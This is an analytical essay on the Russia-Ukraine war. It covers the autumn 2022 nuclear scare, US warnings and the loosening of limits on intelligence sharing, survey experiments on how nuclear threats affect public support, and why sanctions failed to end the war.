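By late summer Ukrainian troops were closing in on Kherson and threatening to trap the Russian units there against the Dnipro river. In a 2024 report for CNN, *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, Sciutto writes that officials saw a catastrophic loss there as a "potential trigger" for nuclear use. Putin had told Russians that Kherson was now part of Russia, so he might treat a rout as an attack on Russia itself.

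Then Western agencies picked up Russians discussing a nuclear strike. The accounts disagree about how senior those Russians were. An official told Sciutto that "lower levels of the Russian system" were talking about it. David Sanger of the New York Times reports in *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (2024) that some conversations involved the units that would move or deploy the weapons, and that one of Russia's most senior commanders discussed the logistics of setting one off on the battlefield. AP quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's book *War* as describing "highly sensitive, credible conversations inside the Kremlin" showing that Putin was seriously considering nuclear use.

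Adam Entous reported in The New York Times (2025) that in October 2022 American intelligence overheard General Sergei Surovikin, Russia's commander in Ukraine, talking about using tactical nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnipro and heading for Crimea.

These differences matter because a general thinking aloud about his options is much weaker evidence than a president weighing an order. None of these accounts describes an intercepted order. The dates are also hard to reconcile. On 6 October Biden told donors in New York that the use of a tactical weapon could end in "Armageddon". According to Sanger, Biden based the remark directly on intercepts he had recently been briefed on. But Moscow didn't announce Surovikin's appointment as overall commander until two days later. Either the Americans overheard Surovikin while he held a lesser command, or Biden had other conversations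 in mind.

### What the 50 percent meant

The 50 percent figure that people remember from the episode is misleading on its own, because most accounts attach a condition to it. Hennigan (2024), also in the New York Times, gives yet another version of that condition.

| Account | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AP, on Woodward's book | 50% | Ukraine surrounds 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson |
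| Sanger | 50% or higher | Ukraine destroys Russia's defensive lines and looks able to retake Crimea |
| Hennigan | 50% | Ukraine breaches the defences of Crimea |
| The New York Times | 5–10% before the Surovikin intercept, then 50% | Russian lines in the south collapse |

These four sources may not be independent, since they may all describe one assessment, or successive drafts of it, as different officials remembered it. Perkovich also gives the figure, which he takes from Woodward. Woodward's *Excerpts From 'War'* describes the estimate rising from about 5 percent to 10 and then to "a coin flip", but omits the condition. Readers of that version could easily think that American intelligence considered a nuclear strike as likely as not.

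The overall risk of nuclear use depended on how likely a Russian collapse was. Suppose analysts saw a 20 percent chance of a collapse, a 50 percent chance of nuclear use if one happened, and very little chance of it otherwise. The overall probability would then be about 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), which is no higher than the top of the earlier range.

But the conditional figure is the one that matters for decisions about aid. If a collapse would bring a 50 percent chance of nuclear use, any help that makes a collapse more likely raises the nuclear risk by about half as much. A donor who accepted at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk, as in the earlier example, would have to refuse anything that raised the chance of a collapse by more than 0.2 points. The HIMARS rockets Ukraine was already firing surely did more than that, and the United States kept supplying them. So officials either valued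 Ukrainian success far more than that limit implies or did not take the 50 percent figure literally. Sanger writes that nobody knew how to judge its accuracy. General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, described the problem to him as a "nuclear paradox": the better the Ukrainians did, the more likely Putin was to threaten to use a bomb, or to reach for one.

### The warnings to Moscow

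According to Woodward, Sullivan had set up a team in May 2022 to plan for unlikely disasters, including nuclear use, and it wrote a playbook of responses. In the autumn Sullivan, Milley and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin played out moves and countermoves at the Pentagon. The options ranged from a warning shot that killed nobody to a conventional strike inside Russia. Biden told his advisers privately that he would not respond with nuclear weapons if Russia used them on the battlefield in Ukraine. Officials told Sanger that the response would still have to be dramatic, and might be a conventional attack on the units that had fired the weapon.

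In public Sullivan promised only "catastrophic" consequences. Bloomberg Government's *Preventing Nuclear ‘Armageddon’ Hinges on US Policy of Ambiguity* (2022) quotes the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, who called this a fairly clear deterrent threat and thought he had left out the details for deterrent and political reasons. The threat also had a credibility problem, because Biden and Sullivan believed that any armed clash with Russian forces could easily lead to a third world war. Like Putin, they were threatening something they badly wanted to avoid.

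Austin gave the most specific warning now public in a phone call to Shoigu on 21 October. Woodward read part of the call on NPR (2024) from what he described as a literal transcript. Austin told Shoigu that Washington knew Russia was contemplating tactical nuclear use. India TV's *US urged Russia not to use nuclear weapons* (2024) reports from Woodward's book that Austin warned that the United States would reconsider the constraints on its own conduct, and that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. Shoigu said he did not take kindly to threats. The Pentagon's summary that day mentioned only the importance of keeping lines of communication open.

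Austin's warning shows that restraint can leave a government with something to threaten. Because Washington had withheld some weapons and kept some limits in place, it could threaten to send those weapons and lift those limits, which would penalize Russia without firing at Russian forces. Some of the limits that critics blame on fear may therefore have helped to deter Russia, although no official in these accounts gives this as the reason for them.

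Western governments largely avoided nuclear threats of their own, both in autumn 2022 and in the rest of the war. Perkovich notes that senior American officials never even said that all options were on the table. France was a partial exception. Its foreign minister reminded Putin on the first day of the invasion that NATO was a nuclear alliance too. In March 2022 Macron put three of France's four missile submarines to sea at once, which he did not announce but meant Russia to notice.

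Washington also asked China and India to speak to Moscow. American officials briefed Scholz before he visited Beijing so that he could share the intelligence with Xi. Xi then spoke publicly against nuclear use. The officials who talked to Sciutto believe that Chinese and Indian pressure helped, though one admitted, "I can't demonstrate this positively." The timing makes this more plausible for India than for China. Scholz was in Beijing on 4 November, about a week after Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons. If China influenced that statement, it must have done so earlier and in private, and Sanger could not establish what Xi told the Russians. India's defence minister warned Shoigu at almost the same time that Putin changed his tone.

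The best-known warning came even later, in mid-November, after Russian troops had left Kherson. CIA director William Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Turkey. Naryshkin apparently thought Burns had come to negotiate an armistice and began by insisting that Russia keep the land it held. Burns told Sanger that he warned of "clear consequences" and that Naryshkin swore Putin did not intend to use a nuclear weapon. The meeting came too late to have ended this crisis, though it may have helped prevent a later one.

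### Was the danger real?

Burns said publicly in London in September 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of tactical nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, but that the West should not let Russian sabre-rattling intimidate it. Perkovich, who is generally sceptical of Russian threats, counts that autumn's threat as the only serious nuclear threat of the war. He has heard vague hints that the intelligence included activity that might have been preparation of tactical weapons. But he acknowledges that no details are public, and in the chart where he rates the threat as urgent, he assumes for illustration that such preparations took place.

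Sanger and Sciutto both report that the United States saw no nuclear weapons moving, but an official told Sciutto that Russia might have been able to prepare one or two small ones without the Americans noticing.

Officials, or the journalists they talked to, may also have exaggerated the danger. The day after Biden's Armageddon remark, an official told CNN (2022) that it was not based on any new information about Russia's nuclear posture, and AP's *Biden’s ‘Armageddon’ talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022) treated the remark as going further than the intelligence did. This does not quite contradict Sanger's later account. "Posture" normally means how forces are deployed and how ready they are, so an official could truthfully say that it had not changed while keeping quiet about the intercepts. But officials chose what to release both times, and readers in October 2022 would have concluded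 that Biden knew nothing new, while readers in March 2024 would have concluded that he had known something terrifying.

Moscow could have staged the whole episode, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. Before the invasion, Washington had published intelligence that plainly came from inside the Russian system, so Russian officers had good reason to assume that the Americans were listening. The dirty-bomb campaign, in which Shoigu also telephoned the French and Turkish ministers, started and stopped suddenly, as a planned performance would. Naryshkin's mistake about the purpose of his meeting suggests that some people in Moscow expected fear to make the Americans negotiate. But Russian officers had been talking carelessly about their tactical plans since the first weeks of the invasion, so a real discussion could have leaked in the same way.

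The readings are partly compatible. Some Russian commanders probably discussed using nuclear weapons, and the Kremlin probably exploited American alarm as far as it could. There is little evidence that Putin came close to ordering a nuclear strike.

Events did not test the estimate either. Russia pulled its troops out of Kherson in reasonable order, so Ukraine never surrounded 30,000 of them, and the front stopped at the river, well short of Crimea. Russia's loss of the city without a nuclear response is therefore weak evidence of how it would have responded to the disaster that American analysts were worried about.

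It may be a long time before anyone can settle this. *The Jakarta Post*'s "Ukraine 2022 the biggest nuclear crisis since Cuba 1962" (2024) compares the White House's secrecy with Kennedy's. The comparison also gives a reason to be cautious about memoirs, since early insider accounts of the Cuban missile crisis left out Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the full story took more than 25 years to come out. The officials who talked about 2022 had reasons to shape the story too. Critics accused them of arming Ukraine too slowly, and a narrowly avoided nuclear war would help justify their caution. Even so, the preparations are hard to explain as self-justification after the fact, since officials made them in secret at the time. According to Hennigan, they rushed supplies to Europe in case of an attack.

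### What the scare changed

In October 2022, according to the New York Times investigation, the CIA began secretly supporting Ukrainian drone attacks on Sevastopol, the main Russian naval base in Crimea. American support therefore grew in the area closest to the feared trigger for nuclear war, at a time when it should have shrunk if that fear governed policy. Washington may have thought that damaging ships was much less dangerous than threatening to retake the peninsula. But officials who believed that any pressure on Crimea could start a nuclear war would hardly have approved this support.

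Within weeks, American officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, where the US Army has its European headquarters, were also planning the next year's offensive with the Ukrainians. Ukraine's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wanted to drive towards Melitopol and cut off the Russian forces in Crimea, which is close to the scenario in the CIA's warning. Some American generals urged caution, and Pentagon officials suggested that Ukraine might do better to seek a deal. The Pentagon's worry, according to the investigation, was whether it could supply enough weapons.

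The scare also cannot have started the pause in approving new types of weapon, because that pause began in June. The scare may have prolonged the pause, and it probably helped make Crimea such a sensitive subject in the long argument over ATACMS. Its effect was real but narrower than the dramatic accounts suggest.

### Starlink and Crimea

Elon Musk, a businessman, made one of the most cautious decisions of that autumn. Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX. In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, but they lost their connection and washed ashore. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, Starlink coverage near Crimea had never been on, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it there. This corrected Isaacson's 2023 biography, which said Musk had ordered engineers to switch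 the coverage off.

Musk refused because he feared escalation. He told Isaacson the Russian ambassador had warned him that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. He also wrote publicly that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", and later added that American sanctions barred the service in Crimea without government approval. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered coverage cut during Ukraine's advance in the Kherson region in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

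This is unusually clear evidence that a Russian nuclear warning worked, because a Russian official gave it privately to the man who made the decision, who then cited it as a reason. It also shows how much a warning's effect depends on who receives it. About a month later the American government helped Ukraine attack the same harbour. Russia responded by suspending a deal on Ukrainian grain exports for a few days.

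### Which targets the United States would help to hit

Limits on intelligence are in one way more revealing than limits on weapons, because shortages cannot explain them. Sending Kyiv the coordinates of a Russian headquarters does not use up any American stocks. The United States might still refuse to send them because a precise tip may expose its source, or because a state that helps to plan particular attacks may legally become a party to the war.

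Intelligence sharing ran mainly through Wiesbaden. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes how more than 300 staff under Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue set up a centre there that combined American and allied intelligence and listed priority targets. The Ukrainians received each target's coordinates and priority level over a secure system, but not the source of the intelligence. In mid-2022 they used this help to hit the headquarters of Russia's 58th Army. The headquarters moved several times, and the Americans found it again each time.

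Officers argued about whether they could use the word "target" for the Russian forces they located for Ukraine. They settled on "points of interest" for forces on the ground, so that anyone asked whether he had passed a target to the Ukrainians could say no without technically lying. The White House also forbade sharing the whereabouts of Russia's most senior leaders, but the United States reportedly gave Ukraine the locations of mobile headquarters, and Ukrainian strikes on these killed generals. Axios' *Pentagon denies U.S. is providing Ukraine intel to kill Russian generals* (2022) reports the Pentagon's denial that it shared intelligence with the intent of killing generals. Official statements on this subject were often carefully worded.

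The United States could not fully control how Ukraine used the intelligence it shared. In April 2022, on a routine call with Ukrainian officers, American naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine sank it soon afterwards without having told the Americans that it planned to. American officials were angry and alarmed, but they kept sharing the positions of Russian ships.

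The rules loosened step by step. The last row below comes from a Wall Street Journal report, and the others come from Jones and the Times investigation.

| When | New permission | Previous rule |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Data for attacking Russian forces in the occupied Donbas and Crimea | No targeting data that would help Ukraine retake those areas |
| October 2022 | CIA support for drone attacks on Sevastopol | Only warships outside Crimea's territorial waters |
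| May 2024 | Help with strikes up to about 50 miles inside Russia | No help with targets in Russia |
| By September 2024 | CIA help with selected targets deeper in Russia | CIA barred from sharing intelligence on targets in Russia |
| Late 2024 | Help with long-range missile and drone strikes in part of southern Russia | The 50-mile zone and single exceptions |
| October 2025 | Help with long-range strikes on Russian energy facilities | American officials had discouraged such strikes |

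Several motives shaped the decision of May 2024. The American generals first wanted a strike zone reaching about 190 miles into Russia, so that Ukraine could hit the airfields used by the planes bombing Kharkiv. Austin objected because he did not want to divert ATACMS from a campaign against Crimea. The generals then offered a choice between roughly 50 miles and nearly 100, and Biden chose the smaller zone against their advice. Because the scarcity of missiles had already ruled out the largest zone, Biden's choice of 50 miles over 100 is better evidence of caution about Russia's reaction than the rejection of the 190-mile zone.

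Later that year the CIA could request exceptions, which it called "variances". For an attack on an ammunition depot at Toropets, 290 miles north of the Ukrainian border, its officers described the depot's weak points, worked out how many drones Ukraine would need and plotted routes around Russian air defences. Washington also relaxed its rule against sending military personnel and sent about a dozen officers to Kyiv as "subject matter experts", a title chosen to avoid recalling the advisers sent to Vietnam. Their number later rose to about three dozen, and near the end of Biden's term they could visit command posts closer to the front.

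Jones concludes that these steps made the United States part of Ukraine's process for finding and destroying targets, and increased the risk that it would be drawn into the war. He takes much of the secret detail from the Times investigation, so his account does not independently confirm it. Officials told reporters in 2022 that they refused to help with targets in Russia to avoid a wider war, as one would expect if Russia's nuclear weapons were restraining them. But they relaxed the rule when Ukraine was in trouble, first at Kharkiv and then when North Korean troops arrived. No account suggests that they had decided Russia's nuclear weapons were less dangerous.

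The sharpest cut in intelligence came in March 2025, when Trump suspended sharing for about a week after a public quarrel with Zelensky. He did it to push Zelensky towards negotiations, and it had nothing to do with nuclear danger. According to Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025), the pause affected even the information that Ukraine used to warn of incoming missiles and drones.

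Seven months later Trump approved help with strikes on Russian energy facilities, a kind of target that had worried Biden's officials. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russia's nuclear threats constrained Biden but failed to intimidate Trump. The energy strikes support his argument, but the Tomahawk decision that same month fits it less well, because Trump cited the danger of escalation as one of his two reasons for refusing.

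## Surveys and experiments on how nuclear threats change public support

A nuclear threat can influence voters as well as officials. In April 2022 SWP argued that Moscow was trying to intimidate the Western public, not just governments. A government whose voters fear escalation has a reason to hold back even if its intelligence agencies are not alarmed.

Russian nuclear threats reduce public support for Ukraine only if they make people think nuclear use is more likely, and if people who think so want their governments to do less. Researchers have good experimental evidence that nuclear risk lowers support, but much weaker evidence that Russian threats change how much risk people see.

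### What people would trade to avoid a nuclear strike

The best evidence on how people weigh nuclear risk comes from *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, which Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 10,011 voting-age citizens, about 2,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy. Each person chose between two strategies for ending the war, and did this for four different pairs. Each strategy listed nine expected results, including deaths, the cost of aid, the land Ukraine would give up and the chance of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine.

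A computer set each of the nine at random, so strategies with a 10 percent nuclear risk were, on average, no better or worse in other ways than strategies with no risk. If people chose the riskier strategies less often, the risk must have been the reason.

| What changed in the strategy | From | To | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land Ukraine gives up | None | Everything behind the 2023 front line (16%) | −11 points |
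| Ukraine's independence | Full | Russian influence over its government | −11 points |
| Ukrainian civilians killed | 4,000 | 16,000 | −10 points |
| Risk of a nuclear strike on Ukraine | 0% | 10% | −9 points |
| Ukrainian soldiers killed | 12,500 | 50,000 | −8 points |
| The respondent's country's total aid | 0.2% of GDP | 0.6% of GDP | −5 points |
| Russian soldiers killed | 25,000 | 100,000 | No clear effect |

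Nuclear risk mattered about as much as Ukrainian deaths and almost as much as the loss of the occupied land. Money mattered much less, even at 0.6 percent of GDP, about three times the rate at which NATO countries have given aid. Rudolph and colleagues estimate that aid would have to reach 2.6 percent of GDP, or $703 billion for the United States, to put people off as much as the worst political outcome for Ukraine. But they described the cost as a share of the national economy, and people might have minded more if it had been presented as a household tax bill.

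If the effect of risk is linear, the results also imply that respondents would on average have accepted about 12 percentage points (11/9 × 10) of added nuclear risk to keep Ukraine from losing the land. That is more than a hundred times the 0.1-point limit in the earlier example of a cautious donor.

One explanation is that the strike in the experiment hits Ukraine, not the respondent's own country. Under the same linear assumption, people treated a strike that was certain to happen as about as bad as 110,000 civilian deaths. One bomb on a city might kill that many, but a nuclear war between NATO and Russia would kill far more. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers, as a president who accepted a 12 percent risk would.

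### The same risk, different views of Ukraine

Rudolph and colleagues also asked people about NATO, American imperialism and whether Russia had reason to feel threatened, and divided them into quarters based on their answers. The most pro-Western and most anti-Western quarters reacted similarly to the stated nuclear risk. But the pro-Western quarter was 25 percentage points more likely to choose a strategy in which Ukraine kept all its land than one in which it gave up everything behind the front line, while the anti-Western quarter was indifferent between the two. In terms of the earlier formula, the two groups roughly agree on how bad nuclear use would be but not on the value of helping Ukraine.

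They also disagree about which kinds of help are dangerous. In a second experiment, each person read about one randomly chosen kind of help and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Average support was close to the middle of the scale for air defence alone, for air defence with tanks, and for both with combat aircraft. LMU Munich's summary of the study, *Western populations endorse support for Ukraine* (2026), describes most people as clearly endorsing military support, which is a stronger claim than these averages justify.

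Support rose slightly when the package included tanks and aircraft, although Rudolph and colleagues had expected it to fall as the weapons became more offensive. On the seven-point scale, people rated this package 0.3 points more likely than air defence alone to lead to a third world war. But they also rated Ukraine's chances almost half a point higher with it, and thought it would help end the war sooner.

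Sending NATO troops was the least popular option, with an average rating of 3.0. Respondents thought troops would add much more than the weapons to the risk of a world war (0.78 points) without helping Ukraine more. Even the pro-Western quarter of respondents opposed sending them. Voters, like NATO governments, therefore distinguished mainly between arming Ukraine and fighting for it.

The anti-Western quarter of respondents thought sending aircraft made a world war more likely, while the pro-Western quarter thought only sending troops did, though both had lived through the same months of Russian threats. Some people may have formed an opinion of the aid first and then judged the danger to fit it. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule this out, because they randomised the kind of aid and not people's beliefs about its consequences.

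### Do Russian threats change what people believe?

In the first experiment, the questionnaire gave people the probability of a nuclear strike. Real voters have to guess it, and Russian threats are meant to influence the guess. In a large survey in Germany, Wucherpfennig et al. found that large shares of the public considered Russia's nuclear threats credible, and that those who did were much less willing to give Ukraine modern weapons. Wucherpfennig et al. conclude that nuclear coercion can work indirectly, by limiting what democratic leaders can do at home.

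The researchers also tried to change how participants saw the threat by varying what they read, but this had very little effect. The link between finding the threat credible and opposing arms deliveries is therefore a correlation among people who already held different views. A German who distrusts NATO, for example, might oppose sending tanks for that reason and also tell an interviewer that Putin's threats are credible.

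The experiment may not have shifted people's views because a few sentences in a questionnaire are too weak compared with a real threat. Another plausible reason is that Germans had already heard so much about Russian nuclear weapons that they had made up their minds. If so, voters are influenced by their existing awareness of Russia's arsenal, and individual threats, such as another speech by Medvedev, should add little.

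### Does opinion explain the differences between countries?

Voters' fear of nuclear war does not seem to explain why some governments were bolder than others. In the five-country experiment, the British reacted most strongly to nuclear risk, choosing strategies with no nuclear risk 56 percent of the time and strategies with a 10 percent risk 44 percent of the time. Yet Britain was the first country to promise Ukraine Western tanks and long-range missiles. Germans chose the strategies with no nuclear risk 52 percent of the time, so they seem to have cared less about the risk, although their government has been much more hesitant about missiles.

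Public views on Ukraine's future don't match policy much better. Germans objected to giving up Ukrainian land as strongly as the British did. The French cared less about Ukraine's full independence, yet France sent long-range missiles soon after Britain did, and the French president was the first to talk openly about sending troops.

Rudolph and colleagues conclude that differences between governments probably come from political institutions rather than from what most voters want. They note that a party can win power in the United States or Britain with the support of about a quarter of voters, whereas a governing coalition in Germany or Italy needs about half. This may be true, but they did not test it. It also does not predict which way policy will go, since a party that needs only a quarter of voters could win with either the pro-Western quarter or the anti-Western one. American policy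 changed greatly between Biden and Trump under the same institutions.

Public opinion on particular weapons matches government policy more closely, at least in Germany. In March 2024 the University of Hamburg (2024) found that 62.8 percent of Germans opposed sending Taurus missiles, which their government has refused to supply. More than 70 percent opposed sending German soldiers to Ukraine as trainers, and 81 percent opposed sending ground troops. But over half supported sending ammunition, tanks or anti-aircraft missiles, all of which Germany had already sent.

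This could mean that German leaders followed public opinion, but the public could equally have followed its leaders. Scholz had spent months arguing that Taurus missiles were too dangerous to send, and he had probably persuaded some people. A survey taken before Germany sent tanks and repeated afterwards with the same people would be better evidence of which came first.

### Experiments with legislators and officials

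Legislators are closer than voters to decisions about which missiles to send, so it helps to test them as well. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, ran an experiment with British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants imagined a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. They were randomly assigned to read either an ambiguous warning that did not explicitly threaten nuclear use or an explicit nuclear threat. In some of the explicit versions, an automated system would launch the nuclear weapons.

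People who read an explicit threat thought Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons and were more willing to give in. Automating the threat sometimes strengthened both effects. It also had a drawback for Russia, because members of the public who read the automated threat became more supportive of military spending than those who read the ambiguous one.

Peace Research Center Prague found that Russia's actual nuclear signals have mostly been vague. Russia may prefer vague warnings because it loses little by abandoning them. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an earlier American experiment in which people punished a leader for not carrying out an explicit nuclear threat but not for dropping an ambiguous one. Putin has less to fear from voters than an American president does, but he also has a reputation to protect abroad.

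Estonia is an awkward stand-in for Ukraine. Britain would be bound to help Estonia as a fellow NATO member, and MPs who would give in over Estonia might give in sooner over a country with no such guarantee. The experiment also compares one kind of threat with another, so it does not show what MPs would have done if Russia had made no threat. Russia's nuclear arsenal might have a large influence even then.

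Officials may also pay attention to public opinion. Herzog (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy jobs. The researchers varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike. High support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Public support also strongly affected how credible they found other countries' nuclear threats. The experiment concerned using nuclear weapons, not sending arms, but its results make it more plausible that frightened voters could influence a cabinet.

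### If Russia carried out the threat

Fear of a nuclear strike makes people more cautious, but an actual strike might make them less cautious. The COVID States Project's *American attitudes towards Russia's invasion of Ukraine* found that Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed on an aggressive response if Russia used nuclear weapons, even if it drew NATO or the United States further into the war.

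Few Americans seem to have wanted a nuclear response. Peach, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *American Public Opinion on US Responses to Russia's Nuclear Threats in Ukraine*, used a 2022 survey that described three ways Russia might use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Respondents generally preferred to respond with conventional force, and they explained their choices mostly by what would work militarily and less by ethics. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a British research group, found similar caution in a poll it published in February 2023, *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*. Respondents were strongly reluctant to support nuclear retaliation for a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine.

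These preferences are close to the conventional response that Biden's advisers were considering in autumn 2022. They also suggest that Russia gains more from threatening a nuclear strike than it would from carrying one out, because a strike would probably destroy the public caution it had been relying on. But people answering a survey about an imaginary attack may be willing to accept more risk than they would after a real one.

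### Whether repeated threats wear off

The evidence is mixed on whether people worry less after hearing the same threats for years. A survey for Gallup International at the end of 2023 found that fear of nuclear use around the world had not fallen significantly that year, although Russia's threats had been less urgent than in 2022. About two-fifths of respondents still saw a high risk, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine among countries where least fear nuclear threat, poll finds* (2024).

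The evidence from Germany is mixed. Liviu Horovitz and Michal Onderco wrote in War on the Rocks in October 2023 that Germans had become more open to nuclear weapons in 2022 but had since started to return to their earlier views. Their surveys followed the same people over time, which makes the change easier to trust. Margarete Klein, a Russia specialist at SWP, said in Ukrinform's *Germany's support for Ukraine remains strong, but fear of escalation is growing* that Russian threats were making Germans more afraid. This is an expert's impression, not a survey result. Both claims could be right, because the surveys measured attitudes to nuclear weapons rather than fear of war.

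Rudolph and colleagues measured the effect of nuclear risk only once, in the summer of 2023, before Ukraine had fired American missiles into Russia. Voters may weigh the same risk differently now that Ukraine has done so without a nuclear response.

Researchers have repeated a similar experiment in Ukraine, asking people to choose between war strategies that differed partly in their risk of a nuclear strike. According to Rudolph and colleagues, Ukrainians in 2022 overwhelmingly preferred to keep fighting for their land and independence whatever the nuclear risk. By 2024 they were somewhat less determined to recover all their territory, but almost as determined to keep their independence. Ukrainians were also among the people least afraid of nuclear use in the Gallup International survey, although any Russian strike would most likely hit them.

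## Why sanctions did not end the war

Sanctions are a useful comparison with weapons because Western governments could use them to hurt Russia's economy with little fear of nuclear war. If that fear was the main thing holding the West back, governments should have been much bolder with sanctions than with weapons. They were in the first week of the war, but they then left large gaps in the sanctions for years, mostly for reasons to do with fuel prices, lawsuits and their own companies.

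### The main measures

Russia entered the war with about $640 billion in gold and foreign currency, which it had saved partly to protect itself from sanctions. Within days Western governments froze what they could reach, around €290 billion (Balliauw 2026, *The Euroclear Saga*). Central banks spend such reserves to support their currency in a panic, so the freeze made it harder for Russia to stop a run on the rouble. The rouble did crash, but the central bank raised its interest rate to 20 percent and restricted transfers abroad to stabilise it. High energy prices then helped Russia take in over $200 billion more from abroad in 2022 than it paid out, which made up for most of the frozen money.

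The EU also cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. A bank without SWIFT can still move money, but more slowly and expensively. The EU spared the banks that handled energy payments. In November 2026, nearly five years into the war, the European Commission was still proposing to disconnect about 60 more banks, as Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports.

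Export controls targeted Russia's arms industry. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, including chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. It expected Russia to use up its stocks and run short of parts for missiles, aircraft and tanks.

Oil was harder to sanction because the West needed it too. The EU stopped importing most seaborne Russian crude in December 2022, but a complete ban on handling it could have taken millions of barrels a day off the world market. So the EU, the United States and their partners let their companies keep carrying Russian oil to countries such as India and China, as long as the buyer paid no more than a price cap, at first $60 a barrel. Shipping companies, insurers and banks face sanctions if they help to sell oil above the cap, according to tu.no's *EU låser oljepristaket i ny sanksjonspakke mot Russland*.

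The most aggressive measures came in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration sanctioned two large Russian oil companies, Gazprom Neft and Surgutneftegas, and in October Trump sanctioned the two largest, Rosneft and Lukoil. A foreign bank or refinery that deals with any of these companies risks losing access to the dollar. In August Trump had also put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, though he dropped it six months later. He imposed no such tariff on China in 2025, although China buys more Russian oil than India does.

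### A barrel of oil under the price cap

In October 2026 Russian oil sold for an average of $102.7 a barrel, $22.3 below the world price, according to KSE Institute (2026), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics. The EU's cap on crude is $44, so a seller who obeys it gives up $58.7 a barrel. On a cargo of 700,000 barrels, that is about $41 million, roughly the price of an old tanker.

Russia and its traders have therefore bought many old tankers. This *shadow fleet* has obscure owners and no Western insurance, so the cap does not apply to it. KSE Institute estimates that it carried 78 percent of Russia's seaborne crude in October. The table is based on the assumption that the other 22 percent sold at or below the cap, and it includes a hypothetical case in which oil is much cheaper.

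| Per barrel of crude | October 2026 | Cheaper oil |
|---|---|---|
| World price | $125 | $65 |
| Discount on Russian oil | $22.3 | $15 |
| What Russia gets outside the cap | $102.7 | $50 |
| What Russia gets under the cap | $44 | $44 |
| Average if 22% of crude obeys the cap | $89.8 | $48.7 |
| Loss caused by the cap | 13% | 3% |

The example is simplified, because KSE Institute's average price also covers refined products and already includes whatever effect the cap had. But it shows the cap's main weakness, which is that it costs Russia very little when oil is cheap and gives Russia a strong incentive to evade it when oil is expensive.

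Lowering the cap would not solve this. Wickenden (2026) calculates in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that a fully enforced cap of $30 on crude, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25 percent that month. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer if the cap affects only the 37 percent of oil that travels on tankers with Western owners or insurers, and the rest trades as before. A cut from $102.7 to $30 is 71 percent, and 71 percent of 37 percent is about 26 percent.

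The discount probably hurts Russia more than the cap does. A discount of $22.3 a barrel on 6.8 million barrels a day comes to about $4.7 billion for October, when Russia actually earned $21.1 billion. Sanctions did not cause all of the discount, and some of that money probably went to middlemen with ties to Russian companies.

### Russia's economy from 2022 to 2026

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by a little over 1 percent. The figures below for 2022 to 2025 are rounded and come from Russia's statistics agency, central bank and finance ministry, which have since revised some of them. The figures for 2026 come from KSE Institute and, for revenue, from Reuters, as reported in The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026 despite doubling of* (2026).

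| Year | Growth | Inflation | Federal deficit (roubles) | Oil and gas revenue in the budget (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −1% | 12% | 3.3 trillion | 11.6 trillion |
| 2023 | 4% | 7% | 3.2 trillion | 8.8 trillion |
| 2024 | over 4% | 9.5% | 3.5 trillion | 11.1 trillion |
| 2025 | 1% | 5.6% | 5.6 trillion | 8.5 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.0% (third quarter) | 6.9% (October) | 5.2 trillion (January–October) | 5.5 trillion (January–September) |

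Russia's economic growth in 2023 and 2024 is a poor measure of how well Russians were living. National output includes artillery shells, which add nothing to what households can consume. War spending also left civilian firms short of workers and pushed up prices, and by the end of 2024 the central bank had raised its interest rate to 21 percent to contain inflation. Growth then fell to about 1 percent. Sanctions contributed to this slowdown, but an economy so short of workers would have slowed anyway.

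In 2026 the price of oil rose sharply, yet the Russian budget did not benefit much. Wickenden found that Russia's fossil fuel exports earned €754 million a day in October, the most since December 2022. But The Insider reports that the budget's oil and gas revenue for the first nine months of the year was 17 percent lower than a year earlier. Ukrainian drones had cut production and exports, and the rouble had strengthened, so each dollar of oil sales brought in fewer roubles.

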